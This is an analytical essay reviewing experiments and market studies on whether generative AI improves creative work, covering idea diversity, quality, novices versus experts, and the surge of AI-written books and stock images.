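Weitzman noted that his model leaves out correlated options, and AI makes them a practical problem. Terwiesch and colleagues found that ideas from language models resemble each other more than human ideas do. If a hundred logos share one concept, and the concept accounts for half the variation in quality, the best of them is only 1.77 standard deviations above average. The best of sixteen unrelated logos would be as good. If the concept is weak, the designer can't fix it by choosing among the hundred, so better screening is worth less too. She would gain more from creative direction, such as asking for a different concept.

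A more detailed brief can make this worse. *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* (2026), a paper on AI systems that propose research ideas, models proposals as a mix of associations suggested by the task and random variation. Adding information about the task strengthens the shared associations, so the proposals cluster. If the better ideas are less obvious, this lowers the expected quality of the best proposal in a set of fixed size. But a client who wants a conventional logo may be well served by the obvious associations.

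Very skewed payoffs can reverse the result. Suppose one song in a thousand becomes a hit and the rest earn almost nothing. Even a perfect judge choosing from ten songs would find a hit only about 1 per cent of the time, because the pool rarely contains one. A pool of a thousand contains at least one hit 63 per cent of the time, so someone choosing from it who recognised a hit only one time in fifty would still do better. In such a business, the size of the pool can matter more than taste, at least until the pool is large enough to contain some hits.

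The case for variance is weaker when mistakes are costly. The argument that variance is harmless depends on the firm discarding its bad ideas, which it can do only if it recognises them. A chooser with r = 0.3 who takes her favourite of a hundred options picks a below-average one about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent at r = 0.6. A bank that puts a new logo on every branch therefore has good reason to pay for a chooser with better judgement, or to use a safer source of designs.

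Finally, some work can't be judged until the audience has seen it. The designer's r before release is close to zero, so a hundred private drafts are worth little more than one. Suppose a video maker has ten clips and can predict their success with r = 0.1. Choosing one privately gains her 0.15 standard deviations on average. Releasing all ten and promoting whichever does best gains her up to 1.54, if early viewing figures are reliable and the nine weaker clips do her no harm. According to *Top-k Reading* (2026), also by Gwern, how much to release depends partly on how much of a writer's work each reader will see.

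## Does AI assistance make creative work better, or only faster?

The calculations in the previous section were based on the assumption that AI logos are, on average, as good as a designer's own. Experiments can test that assumption, but a headline such as "AI makes people more creative" can refer to any of four outcomes: how long the work takes, how good the average piece is, how good the best pieces are, or how much the pieces differ when many people use the same tool. AI can improve one of these while making another worse.

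### Time

In the best-known early study, Noy and Zhang tested a GPT chatbot on mid-level professional writing tasks in 2023. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports that Noy and Zhang found the chatbot cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent.

A later experiment on fiction found a much smaller time saving. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) asked 200 people recruited online to write a story of 250 to 350 words. Half of them could use GPT5-Mini, a small OpenAI model. Writers with the AI took 18.6 minutes on average and the others took 20.6, a saving of about a tenth, although the model can produce a story of that length in seconds. Jo and Raghavan suggest that participants used the time they had because they were competing for bonuses, and that reading, assessing and revising AI text takes effort.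 The time limit probably also hid some of the difference. Writers had 20 minutes, plus five more if they missed the word range, so anyone who needed longer without AI had to stop.

In October 2024, Ju and Aral had 2,234 people in the United States make advertisements for a think tank's annual report in 40-minute sessions. Each participant worked either with another person or with an AI agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could chat, write copy and choose or generate images. People paired with the AI submitted 50 per cent more ads each than people in human pairs. But the totals imply about 5.8 ads for one person with the AI and 7.7 for two people together, so the AI replaced only part of a human partner's output. Nobody worked alone, so some of the per-person gain may come from the time people save when they don't have to agree with a partner.

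### Average quality

The best evidence on professionals comes from the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a one-day online workshop there in 2024 and analysed the work of 791 employees. They randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Each pair joined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Everyone worked on a real problem from their own business unit, such as a new product or a change of packaging, and the employees with the best proposals would get to present them to the unit's leaders.

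Evaluators with business and technical backgrounds scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. A gain of 0.37 moves a middling proposal ahead of about 64 per cent of those written by individuals without AI. Adding AI therefore raised an individual's score at least as much as adding a partner did. Giving AI to pairs raised their scores by only about 0.15, which could be due to chance.

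The AI-assisted proposals were also more than twice as long, at nearly 900 words against about 380, and evaluators may have mistaken length for quality. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score higher. This weakens the concern, but few of those proposals were probably as long as the AI-assisted ones, so it is still uncertain how an extra 500 fluent words affected the scores.

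Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas that MBA students had produced for a course in 2021, before chatbots were common, with 200 that GPT-4 produced from the same assignment. The assignment asked for a physical product for college students costing no more than $50. About 20 college-age Americans per idea then said how likely they were to buy the product. The average likelihood was 40.4 per cent for the students' ideas and 46.4 per cent for GPT-4's. When the prompt included six ideas that had done well in earlier classes, GPT-4's average rose to 49.3 per cent.

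To test whether GPT-4 was just better at presenting its ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues had it rewrite the students' ideas in its own style. New raters scored the rewritten versions 0.9 percentage points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's advantage therefore seems to come from the ideas themselves. But MBA students may already pitch well, so polish could matter more for other people. The experiment also compares people to GPT-4 working alone, so it doesn't measure how well people work with it.

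AI assistance can improve one part of a work and worsen another, as it did in Ju and Aral's advertisements. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on seven-point scales. Ads that people made with the AI scored 0.32 points higher for text and 0.14 points lower for images, and raters said they were equally likely to click on either kind. GPT-4o was probably poor at judging images, and newer models may no longer have this weakness.

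Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of ad did not differ overall in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report afterwards. Better text did bring more clicks, and they estimate that this raised the click rate of the AI-assisted ads by about 1 per cent. But only about 0.14 per cent of viewings led to a click, so the clear gain in ratings meant about 14 extra clicks per million viewings, which had almost no commercial value here.

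In the main early study of AI help with fiction, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, others up to five, and the rest none. Then 600 readers rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help. Stories by writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty than those written without AI, and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness, which meant suitability for the audience and the chance of becoming a publishable book. With one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 per cent. Writers with AI ideas rated their own stories no higher than the other writers rated theirs.

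Jo and Raghavan also found that AI help raised technical quality, both in their stories and in a second experiment in which 400 people wrote a short sales pitch for a camera. This evidence is weaker because another AI model scored the writing, and the only check against human judgement was one person's ratings of 40 stories.

### The best pieces

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 400 ideas from GPT-4 and students. GPT-4 produced 35 of the best 40, and the students produced five.

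A higher average can produce almost all of that ratio, even if GPT-4 has no special talent for outstanding ideas. If two sets of 200 ideas follow bell curves with the same spread, and one set is a standard deviation better on average, about 35 ideas from the better set and five from the other will reach the top tenth of all 400. However, Terwiesch and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead was widest among the top fifth of ideas, so the higher average may not explain everything.

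The comparison also depends on what "best" means. A second panel rated the ideas for novelty, and the students scored slightly higher, at about 41 per cent on the scale against 36 or 37 for GPT-4. Terwiesch and colleagues then found that the students and GPT-4 had produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent. GPT-4 dominated among the ideas that people wanted to buy but found less novel. A shop choosing stock for next term might be happy with those, but an inventor looking for something new would have no reason to prefer GPT-4.

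The evidence from Procter & Gamble about the best work is weaker. Among people working alone, 5.8 per cent of those without AI and 7.7 per cent of those with it produced a proposal in the top tenth of all submissions. For pairs, the shares were 9.5 per cent without AI and 15.0 per cent with it. Only the pairs with AI differed reliably from the individuals without it, and the difference between pairs with and without AI could be due to chance.

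The low figure for individuals with AI is a little surprising. If AI had raised every solo proposal by 0.37 standard deviations, about 11.5 per cent of them should have reached the top tenth. Both numbers fall within the margin of error, but AI may have done more to improve weak proposals than to produce outstanding ones.

How people chose among their ideas may have been part of the problem. Everyone in the workshop produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. The AI users still ended up with better ideas because all five of theirs were better to begin with.

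A caption-writing contest also gave a mixed result. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and machines, reports that AI help led to more captions and less effort. Teams of people with AI took the top places, but most of the funniest captions came from people.

### How better pieces make a more uniform set

Youngblood and colleagues think much of the disagreement about AI and creativity comes from confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far one piece departs from what came before, while diversity is how much the pieces in a set differ from each other. A wheat sheaf may be a novel logo for a bakery in a town where all the others use loaves, but if every bakery in the country adopts it in the same year, bakery logos become less diverse.

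In one experiment, people had to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Every idea was unique when people worked without AI, but 94 per cent of the ideas produced with ChatGPT shared concepts with others. Nine people using ChatGPT independently named their toy the "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

This happened because all of these people drew from one source. A language model gives some answers far more often than others, and those answers tend to be good. Imagine a hundred designers, each creating a logo for a different bakery. On their own, they choose among fifty concepts with equal probability, so any two of them match 2 per cent of the time. Then they all ask the same model, which proposes a wheat sheaf, a rolling pin and a rising sun 20 per cent of the time each, and forty other concepts 1 per cent of the time each. Now any two designers match about 12 per cent of the time, and about sixty of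 the bakeries end up with one of the three most common concepts. If those three are better than what the designers would have thought of, most of the bakeries get a better logo.

In one experiment that Youngblood and colleagues cite, each person's ideas were about as diverse with ChatGPT as with a non-AI tool, but the group's ideas as a whole were less diverse with ChatGPT, so no single designer would notice the problem.

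Researchers usually measure how similar texts are by converting each one into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how closely the lists match. A similarity of 1 is the closest possible match. In the product experiment, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 for GPT-4 (0.43 when it had seen past successes). Most of this gap remained after Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite every idea, so GPT-4's prose style was not the main cause. They also reanalysed data from three earlier studies and found the same pattern in each, though the difference was small for GPT-3, an older model.

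Doshi and Hauser also found that access to one AI idea made a story more similar to the others in its group, by 10.7 per cent of the range of similarity scores among unaided stories. With access to five ideas, the increase was only slightly smaller, at 8.9 per cent. They compare this result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from the AI while readers as a group get a narrower range of stories.

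Dell'Acqua and colleagues report no such narrowing at Procter & Gamble, but they measured the gap in quality between the best and worst of a person's five ideas, which was as wide with AI as without it. Ideas can vary just as much in quality while covering the same few subjects. The same experiment does contain a sign of convergence. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, and with AI this difference disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues welcome this as balance, but it also means that the two departments' proposals now differ less from each other.

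A client who needs only one logo can easily do better with many cheap, similar AI options than with a few expensive, varied human ones. In the earlier calculation, the best of a hundred logos was 2.51 standard deviations above average if they were unrelated and 1.77 if they shared a concept. If AI raises the average by a full standard deviation, roughly what the student products suggest, the best AI logo is 2.77 above the human average and beats the best of a hundred unrelated human logos. If AI raises the average by only 0.37, as at Procter & Gamble, the best AI logo is at 2.14 and falls short. But few clients will pay for a hundred human logos, and the best of ten averages only 1.54, which is below the best AI logo in both cases.

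The lost variety may not have been very valuable either. Terwiesch and colleagues found that, on average, the more a student's idea differed from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less people wanted to buy it. But in a business that depends on rare hits, one exception could be worth more than all the other ideas combined.

### Does a person's direction prevent it?

Advocates of taste might answer that these people used AI badly, and that someone with a clear idea of what they wanted would get less generic results. Terwiesch and colleagues tested several ways of steering the model. The table shows the diversity of a hundred ideas from each method, measured as one minus their average similarity.

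| Where the ideas came from | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o told to draft ideas, then make them more varied | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
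| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o asked for one idea in each new session | 0.452 |

Human direction did help. Giving GPT-4o problems that students had identified closed nearly two thirds of the gap between its response to a plain request and the students' own ideas. But random personas, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, closed more than four fifths of it, and generating them takes no taste. Both methods seem to work by giving the model a different starting point each time. The students' problems varied because they came from a whole class, whereas a single designer who gives the same careful brief for every logo supplies only one starting point.

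Asking the model for bolder ideas backfired, because many of them acquired the same features, particularly scents. This suggests that the model has its own clichés of boldness. More eccentric personas did not help either. They moved the model's ideas further from the students', but those ideas then clustered around new themes.

The last row is the closest to ordinary use, where many people each ask a chatbot one question. Its results were by far the least diverse, probably because a model writing a long list has its earlier proposals in context, while a model in a new session starts again with its most likely answer.

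When Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from four companies' models, they could not distinguish the diversity of the pool from that of the students' ideas. One of the four models, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a diversity score of 0.756 by itself, so the main benefit of pooling may be that a firm doesn't have to know in advance which model is most varied. A newer model is not always a safer choice, as OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, scored 0.495 because it kept proposing desk organisers. Asking for more ideas also helped. As the number of GPT-4o ideas grew from 100 to 1,000, they covered more of the range of the students' ideas, though some student ideas remained very different from all of them. These tests measured variety, not purchase intent, so pooling models and asking for more ideas may have reduced quality somewhat.

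Jo and Raghavan studied how people use AI when they can steer it freely. Their story writers spent up to five minutes planning before the AI became available, so they came to it with their own ideas. Even so, 91 per cent asked it for at least one complete draft. The first drafts were strikingly alike, and many began with "I woke up". On measures of meaning and style, they were on average 43 per cent more similar to each other than the submitted texts were. People undid much of this uniformity by editing and asking for changes, but across the two experiments, the finished texts were still reliably more alike than unaided ones on 19 of 28 comparisons.

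People edited more when they had a reason to. Jo and Raghavan promised some participants a bonus for technical quality and others a bonus that only the most original entries could win. Camera pitches by people who had AI were more diverse under the originality bonus on six of seven measures, though still less diverse than pitches by people without AI. Stories also tended to be more diverse under the originality bonus, but that difference could be due to chance. Technical quality was modestly lower under the originality bonus.

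The session records suggest that rewriting the AI's text did more for variety than giving it better instructions. Under the quality bonus, the typical camera pitch took 87 per cent of its three-word phrases from the AI, compared with 67 per cent under the originality bonus. In the story experiment, people working for originality spent up to 50 per cent longer on their prompts, with no matching gain in diversity. Those who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI, but they had chosen to keep little and may have been more independent writers anyway.

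Ju and Aral's study of advertisements offers some support for instructions. Among people working with the AI, those whose messages kept to the task produced more and better ads, with no loss of diversity. Those who handed more of the writing to the AI got better text, but their ads were more alike. Again, people chose how to work, and the more capable ones may have been more likely to keep to the task.

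Direction therefore reduces uniformity, but it rarely eliminated it in these experiments. A designer who wants her logo to stand out has to contribute something that other users of the same model don't, or redraw enough of the model's output. She needs taste to notice that a logo is generic, and taste may also make her willing to redraw it, but none of these experiments measured participants' taste.

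### Novices and experts

Early studies found that AI helps weaker performers most. Noy and Zhang reported larger gains for less skilled workers, and Doshi and Hauser found the same for less creative writers. Doshi and Hauser first tested each writer's creative thinking by asking them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. For low scorers, access to five AI ideas made their stories 10.7 per cent more novel and 11.5 per cent more useful, which put them level with the high scorers. The high scorers wrote well with or without AI and gained almost nothing.

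A simple model explains this. Suppose an AI idea is worth 6 out of 10 for every writer. A writer whose own idea is worth 4 gains two points by using it, and one whose idea is worth 6 gains nothing. A writer whose idea is worth 8 loses two points if she uses the AI's, so she needs to recognise that hers is better. In this model, AI improves the work of weaker writers, but it helps the best ones only if its ideas are better than theirs or it speeds them up.

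Later work on professionals fits this pattern less well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues separated employees who regularly develop new products from those who seldom do. Working alone, the less experienced gained 0.32 standard deviations from AI and the more experienced gained 0.43. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that AI helped the less experienced more. AI did partly replace a knowledgeable colleague for them, since with it they did about as well alone as pairs that included an experienced product developer. However, all the employees knew the company and its products, so even the less experienced were far from beginners.

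The stage of the work may also matter. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (Hou et al., 2025) divides design into ideation, when designers look for a concept, and implementation, when they carry it out. According to InnovationMap, Hou and colleagues gave an AI tool to designers with varying levels of expertise during ideation, and nearly all of them produced substantially more creative graphic designs. The paper's theory gives reason to expect a different result during implementation, because of expertise fixation, the tendency of experts to hold on to the approaches they know. During ideation, an unfamiliar suggestion can shake an expert out of a habit. During implementation, an expert's habits are often what make her quick and precise, and a tool that works differently may interrupt them, which is less of a problem for a novice, who has fewer habits.

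Experience in a craft may improve AI-assisted work more than experience with AI does, if these two findings hold more widely. In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people who had used AI more kept more of its text, which made their work more uniform, and their prompts were no more sophisticated than anyone else's. Youngblood and colleagues report that professional artists get more out of image generators than laypeople do, which suggests that artists use the tools differently.

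### What an afternoon's experiment can't show

Most participants in these experiments were people who take online studies for a few dollars, not creative professionals, and they wrote eight sentences or a hundred words. Procter & Gamble's employees are the main exception, but they worked for a single day, in pairs who mostly did not know each other. A designer who develops a bank's identity over three months shows drafts to the client, finds out what the client really wanted and starts again. Those revisions could cancel out any time AI saves on the first draft, or AI could save more time with every round.

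The researchers also decided what people should make. A participant assigned to write a pitch for a camera cannot decide to improve its lens instead. Paul Graham used "taste" to mean choosing what is worth making, and most of these experiments left little or no room for that choice. The Procter & Gamble workshop left the most, because participants could answer their unit's problem with a new product, a package or a way of selling.

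The experiments also used old models. Most used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and the most recent used GPT5-Mini. Stronger models have probably raised the average quality further. Their effect on diversity is harder to guess, because the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested usually, but not always, produced more varied output than the original GPT-4.

A single session also cannot show how people adapt to a tool, or what happens to their skills when they later work without it. The board game Go provides a much longer record. After the program AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals began to leave the standard openings earlier and more often. Youngblood and colleagues report that this disruption was modest and short-lived when compared with four centuries of recorded games, though a researcher running an experiment in 2017 might have concluded that AI had made Go more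 inventive. Openings had been growing more alike since the early 1980s, long before Go programs played well, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones.

The ratings probably favor AI more than a market would. Raters in these experiments scored each piece separately and saw only a small sample of the set, six stories in Doshi and Hauser's case and about 40 ideas or ads in the others. Someone who sees one bakery logo with a wheat sheaf may well give it a 7, but a customer who has walked past twenty bakeries with wheat sheaves over the door might give it a 4. That matters to the baker, who wanted a logo that would help people remember which shop was his.

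## What happened in markets where output surged?

People in a market have to find a new book or picture before they can like it, whereas researchers in an experiment show the work to raters. Since late 2022, far more new work has entered several markets than before, and researchers have measured how much of it people bought or read. The most detailed evidence comes from books.

### Three times as many books

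Amazon gained about 100,000 new English-language ebooks a month from 2020 to mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) examine whether readers wanted the extra books. Growth varied widely by subject. Travel books had nine times as many releases in their busiest month of 2025 as in their busiest month of 2022, while education and teaching books had slightly fewer.

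Amazon publishes no list of its new books, so Reimers and Waldfogel sampled its search results. For each of 30 categories and each month from 2020 to 2025, they drew ten random pages of 16 books, for a total of 331,360 titles. Small categories are overrepresented in such a sample, so they weighted each book by the number of releases it represents. If a category released 16,000 books in a month, for example, each of the 160 they drew counts as 100.

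The researchers measured how much people used a book by counting its customer ratings. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so the researchers estimated how many each would have six years after release, based on how quickly books of different ages gained ratings between February and April 2026. In a separate set of ebooks with estimated sales, the correlation between ratings and sales (both on a logarithmic scale) was nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Ratings are therefore good enough for comparing large groups of books, but not for judging a single title.

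The researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of the books through Pangram Labs' commercial AI-text detector. They counted a book as an AI book if any text in its preview was flagged as AI, though only about 5 per cent of previews mixed human and AI text. The detector flagged almost nothing published before 2023, which suggests that it rarely misclassifies human prose. But this method can miss AI text later in a book, and it doesn't show whether the writer published the first draft or discarded twenty.

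The table shows their yearly figures. The number of books without detected AI is the total released minus those with detected AI. The last column is calculated backward from their estimates of consumer surplus, explained below.

| Year | Books released | Share with detected AI | Books without detected AI | AI books' share of usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million | about 0% |
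| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 1% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 6% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 12% |

AI books therefore account for most of the growth, while the number of other books changed little. AI books got 61 per cent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, had worse sales ranks, and were rated about 0.2 stars lower out of five. Average usage of new books fell after 2022, mainly because AI books made up more of the total. Books without detected AI were used about as much as before.

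### How more books can help when the average falls

Suppose 1,000 people each publish a novel without AI, and 100 of the novels find a decent readership. Then people publish 2,000 AI novels, and 60 of those do too. The share of successful novels has fallen from 10 per cent to about 5, but readers have 160 novels they like instead of 100.

The Amazon data partly follow this pattern. Reimers and Waldfogel ranked the books released in each category and month by usage, then compared categories where releases grew quickly with those where they grew slowly. Faster growth made no detectable difference to the top 200 books, but beyond rank 600, a doubling of releases went with about 2.3 times as many ratings for the book at a given rank. The surge therefore gave readers more books of middling appeal.

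Reimers and Waldfogel estimated consumer surplus, the value buyers receive beyond what they pay. A reader who would have paid $8 for a $3 novel gets a surplus of $5. Using a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products, they inferred how appealing each book is from how much people use it. They then calculated how much worse off readers would be if the AI books disappeared and they had to choose another book or none.

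The answer depends on how readily readers would switch to another book. The model expresses this as a number, σ, between 0 and 1. At 0, books compete with each other no more than they compete with everything else a person might do. Near 1, one book is almost as good as another. If f is the AI books' share of usage, the gain in surplus is approximately

(1/(1 − f))^(1 − σ) − 1.

With f at 0.118, the gain would be 13.4 per cent at σ = 0 and nothing at σ = 1. Reimers and Waldfogel set σ at 0.443, based on their own earlier research, which gives a gain of 7.2 per cent for 2025, up from 0.4 per cent in 2023 and 3.3 per cent in 2024. The 2025 gain would be 9.8 per cent with σ at 0.25 and 3.2 per cent with σ at 0.75.

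This gain is in the value of one year's new releases, so it would be a much smaller share of the value people get from all the books they could read. The formula also cannot produce a loss, because it assumes that readers compare every title without effort. A book nobody reads therefore adds no value and does no harm. Herbert Simon would have objected that somebody has to look through three million books. If AI books make good ones harder to find, readers gained less than 7 per cent and may have lost overall.

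The estimate has also fallen since the first version of the paper, from January 2026, in which Reimers and Waldfogel suggested that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by NBER, which issues the paper, gives much lower figures. If AI-era books had only replaced earlier ones in equal numbers, surplus would have fallen by 13 per cent. With the actual rise in releases, it grew by about 5 per cent, and a lasting tripling of releases would increase that gain to about 10 per cent.

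These figures aren't directly comparable with the 7 per cent in the May revision. The earlier calculations compared all books from the AI years with all books from the years before, while the May revision compares one year's books with and without those that contain AI text. The abstract of the newest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, gives no percentage and says that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". The May text had already called the gain modest, so the new wording may be a change of emphasis. The new title also replaces "quality" with "usage", a better description of the data.

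### Why do AI books do worse?

Books written with AI might be worse because AI lowers their quality or because weaker writers are more likely to use it. Reimers and Waldfogel call the second explanation author selection, and they tested it by following authors across several books in eight narrow subcategories, such as sports biography and US travel. More than 40 per cent of the books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 per cent of those by returning authors. Among returning authors, those whose earlier books had fewer readers used AI more.

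The researchers found that in 2025, a typical AI book in these subcategories got 78 per cent fewer ratings than a typical book written without AI, but only 29 per cent fewer than one written without AI by the same author. Differences between authors therefore account for more than 60 per cent of the gap.

AI may not account for all of the remaining 29 per cent. Authors who publish both kinds may save their best ideas for the books they write themselves, or use AI when they are in a hurry. The comparison also leaves out authors who published only one kind, including many of the newcomers.

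The data are compatible with a taste explanation, in which AI produces poor books when people with poor judgement use it. But "author selection" covers everything that makes one author's books more widely read than another's, including prose, a mailing list and a good cover designer, so a bestselling author with no taste would count as a strong author.

Authors with more practice publishing AI books did not reliably get more readers for the next one. Comparing books by the same author, the penalty for using AI shrank from 35 per cent in 2023 to 29 per cent in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute this to better models, but the change is small compared with the margin of error, so it could be due to chance.

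Authors who were active before 2023 began releasing more books in 2024. According to the newest version of the paper, their output of books without AI stayed stable, so the increase came from books with AI text.

### Did the extra books take readers from the others?

An author can publish as many books as before and still sell fewer copies of each. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for this effect in 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. They had daily sales figures from one of the five largest publishers. They ran the full text of each novel through Pangram's AI-text detector and classed a book as having substantial AI text if more than a quarter of its passages were flagged.

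AI books made up 20 per cent of Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample but only 12 per cent of sales in the first three months after release. They were one in ten of the books in the top 5 per cent by sales. Their share of the sample is much lower than Reimers and Waldfogel found, partly because Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with almost no sales and studied only fiction, where AI text is less common than in travel or computing. AI books' share of the sample's sales rose to about 20 per cent by the second quarter of 2026.

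Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles with sales grew 19-fold and revenue grew ninefold, so average revenue per selling title fell by more than half. That average would probably have fallen even if nobody had used AI, because the sample includes only books released since January 2023. The first quarter contains few titles, all of them new, while later quarters also contain older titles whose sales have faded.

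A fairer test compares what books earned in their first 90 days, including pre-orders. By that measure, revenue per selling book was lower in six of eight genres for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases. Among books with no detected AI text, it was lower in seven of eight. Adding poorly selling AI books to a market can lower the overall average without reducing what other books earn, but that wouldn't explain the fall among books with no detected AI text.

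The one exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35 per cent. AI text reached that genre later and to a lesser extent than any other, so Chakrabarty and colleagues take the exception as a sign that AI caused the falls elsewhere. This is suggestive, but it rests on one genre, and a fashion for fantasy could also have produced the result. They also found that human-written books held about 88 per cent of the top 25 places where AI books were rarest and 63 per cent where they were most common. Some of that difference would appear even if places were assigned at random, because a larger group of books would take more of them.

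Reimers and Waldfogel found steady usage of human-written books across all of Amazon's categories, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found falling revenue in genre fiction. Both could be right, because genre readers want many similar books and often borrow them through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where trying an unknown author costs nothing extra. In genres where more titles were available through the service, human-written books had a smaller lead over AI books.

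A romance author known as Coral Hart reportedly released more than 200 AI-assisted novels in a year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel. The highest-earning AI book in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample sold 80,431 copies in its first 12 months, and the highest-earning AI byline had only eight AI titles. These are extreme cases, and a writer can't plan to write the year's biggest seller. Most authors who tried AI didn't publish faster afterward. Of the 824 whose output Chakrabarty and colleagues followed, 311 published more per month after their first AI book than before it.

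### More new ideas, but fewer per picture

Books can be popular without being original. Zhou and Lee's *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, an early study from 2024, measured originality directly, using more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 people on an online art platform. According to Digital Business Institute's summary, *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, artists who took up image generators doubled their output in the first month and then settled at about 25 per cent above their old rate. Their ratings rose by up to 50 per cent over time. Their most novel pictures became more novel, but their average picture became less novel.

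In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) asked where the novel work came from. They followed 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023 and matched those who adopted AI with similar artists who didn't. They extracted a description of each picture's subject and plotted it as a point, with similar subjects close together. They then drew the tightest boundary around all the points, like a rubber band around pins on a board, and counted the pictures on the boundary as novel because they were furthest from everything else.

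AI users produced about 2.2 per cent more boundary pictures than the matched artists. When Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the number of pictures each group made, the AI users had about 2.1 per cent fewer. The AI users found more new ideas because they made more pictures, although each picture was slightly less likely to contain one. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that working with AI made people better at finding new ideas in any other way. The differences are small and come from a platform used mostly by hobbyists.

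At first, a few prolific artists produced much of the novelty. Before image generators, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted AI made nearly 35 per cent of their group's boundary pictures. That share rose after the release of Midjourney, an early commercial generator, then fell to about 23 per cent by the end of 2023, after the release of Stable Diffusion, a free model that artists could modify. Among non-users, the top tenth's share stayed above 30 per cent throughout.

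Artists who had explored few subjects before they adopted AI increased their output the most. Those who had explored many changed their output little, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that they kept working as deliberately as before. The study doesn't show whether these artists had better taste than the others.

A slightly lower rate matters little if an artist makes more finds and discards the misses privately. On this platform, however, every picture in the data was published, so viewers had to sort the finds from the misses.

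The boundary also misses some kinds of originality, because it registers strange subjects but not new ways of painting ordinary ones. Zhou and colleagues give the example of Picasso's combination of Western and African art, which might fall well inside the boundary because both already existed. A picture with a strange subject, such as a submarine made of bread, may also be bad.

### Stock images and fan art

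One of the largest stock-image sites, which sell ready-made pictures to businesses and journalists, announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI images and began doing so six months later. It required artists to label AI images and, because of copyright concerns, banned those images from searches built around brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) could therefore compare 1,445 kinds of search where AI images were allowed, such as "tennis ball", with 395 where they weren't, such as "Starbucks". If the two groups followed similar trends before the change and diverged after it, AI was the likely reason.

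The table shows the differences from the seventh month after the announcement, converted from the logarithmic estimates in the paper. (Its introduction gives lower figures for images and total sales, 78 and 39 per cent, apparently by reading the logarithms as percentages.)

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Active artists per month | +89% | −22% |
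| New images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Buyers got more pictures they were willing to pay for, and they bought fewer pictures made without AI. Sales of pictures made without AI fell more than their production did, so artists who carried on without AI also found each picture harder to sell. The platform charged the same price for every image throughout, so buyers did not choose AI images because they were cheaper. Goldberg and Lam could see only whether a picture had ever sold, so they counted one that sold fifty times the same as one that sold once.

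The new pictures were also more varied than the old ones, which seems to contradict the experiments in which AI made people's work more alike. The experiments gave everyone the same task, whereas thousands of stock artists choose their own subjects, and the site rejects images that are too similar to existing ones. AI images mostly appeared in parts of the market that photographers had left empty, and then clustered there. Buyers looking for something unusual have more to choose from, though many of those pictures may resemble each other.

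Goldberg and Lam also estimated the quality of the pictures, using a model trained on which images had sold before AI arrived. New images scored slightly higher, and images made without AI improved a little as well, probably because weaker artists left. The score measures how closely a picture resembles past bestsellers, so it would miss a good picture of a kind that nobody had sold before.

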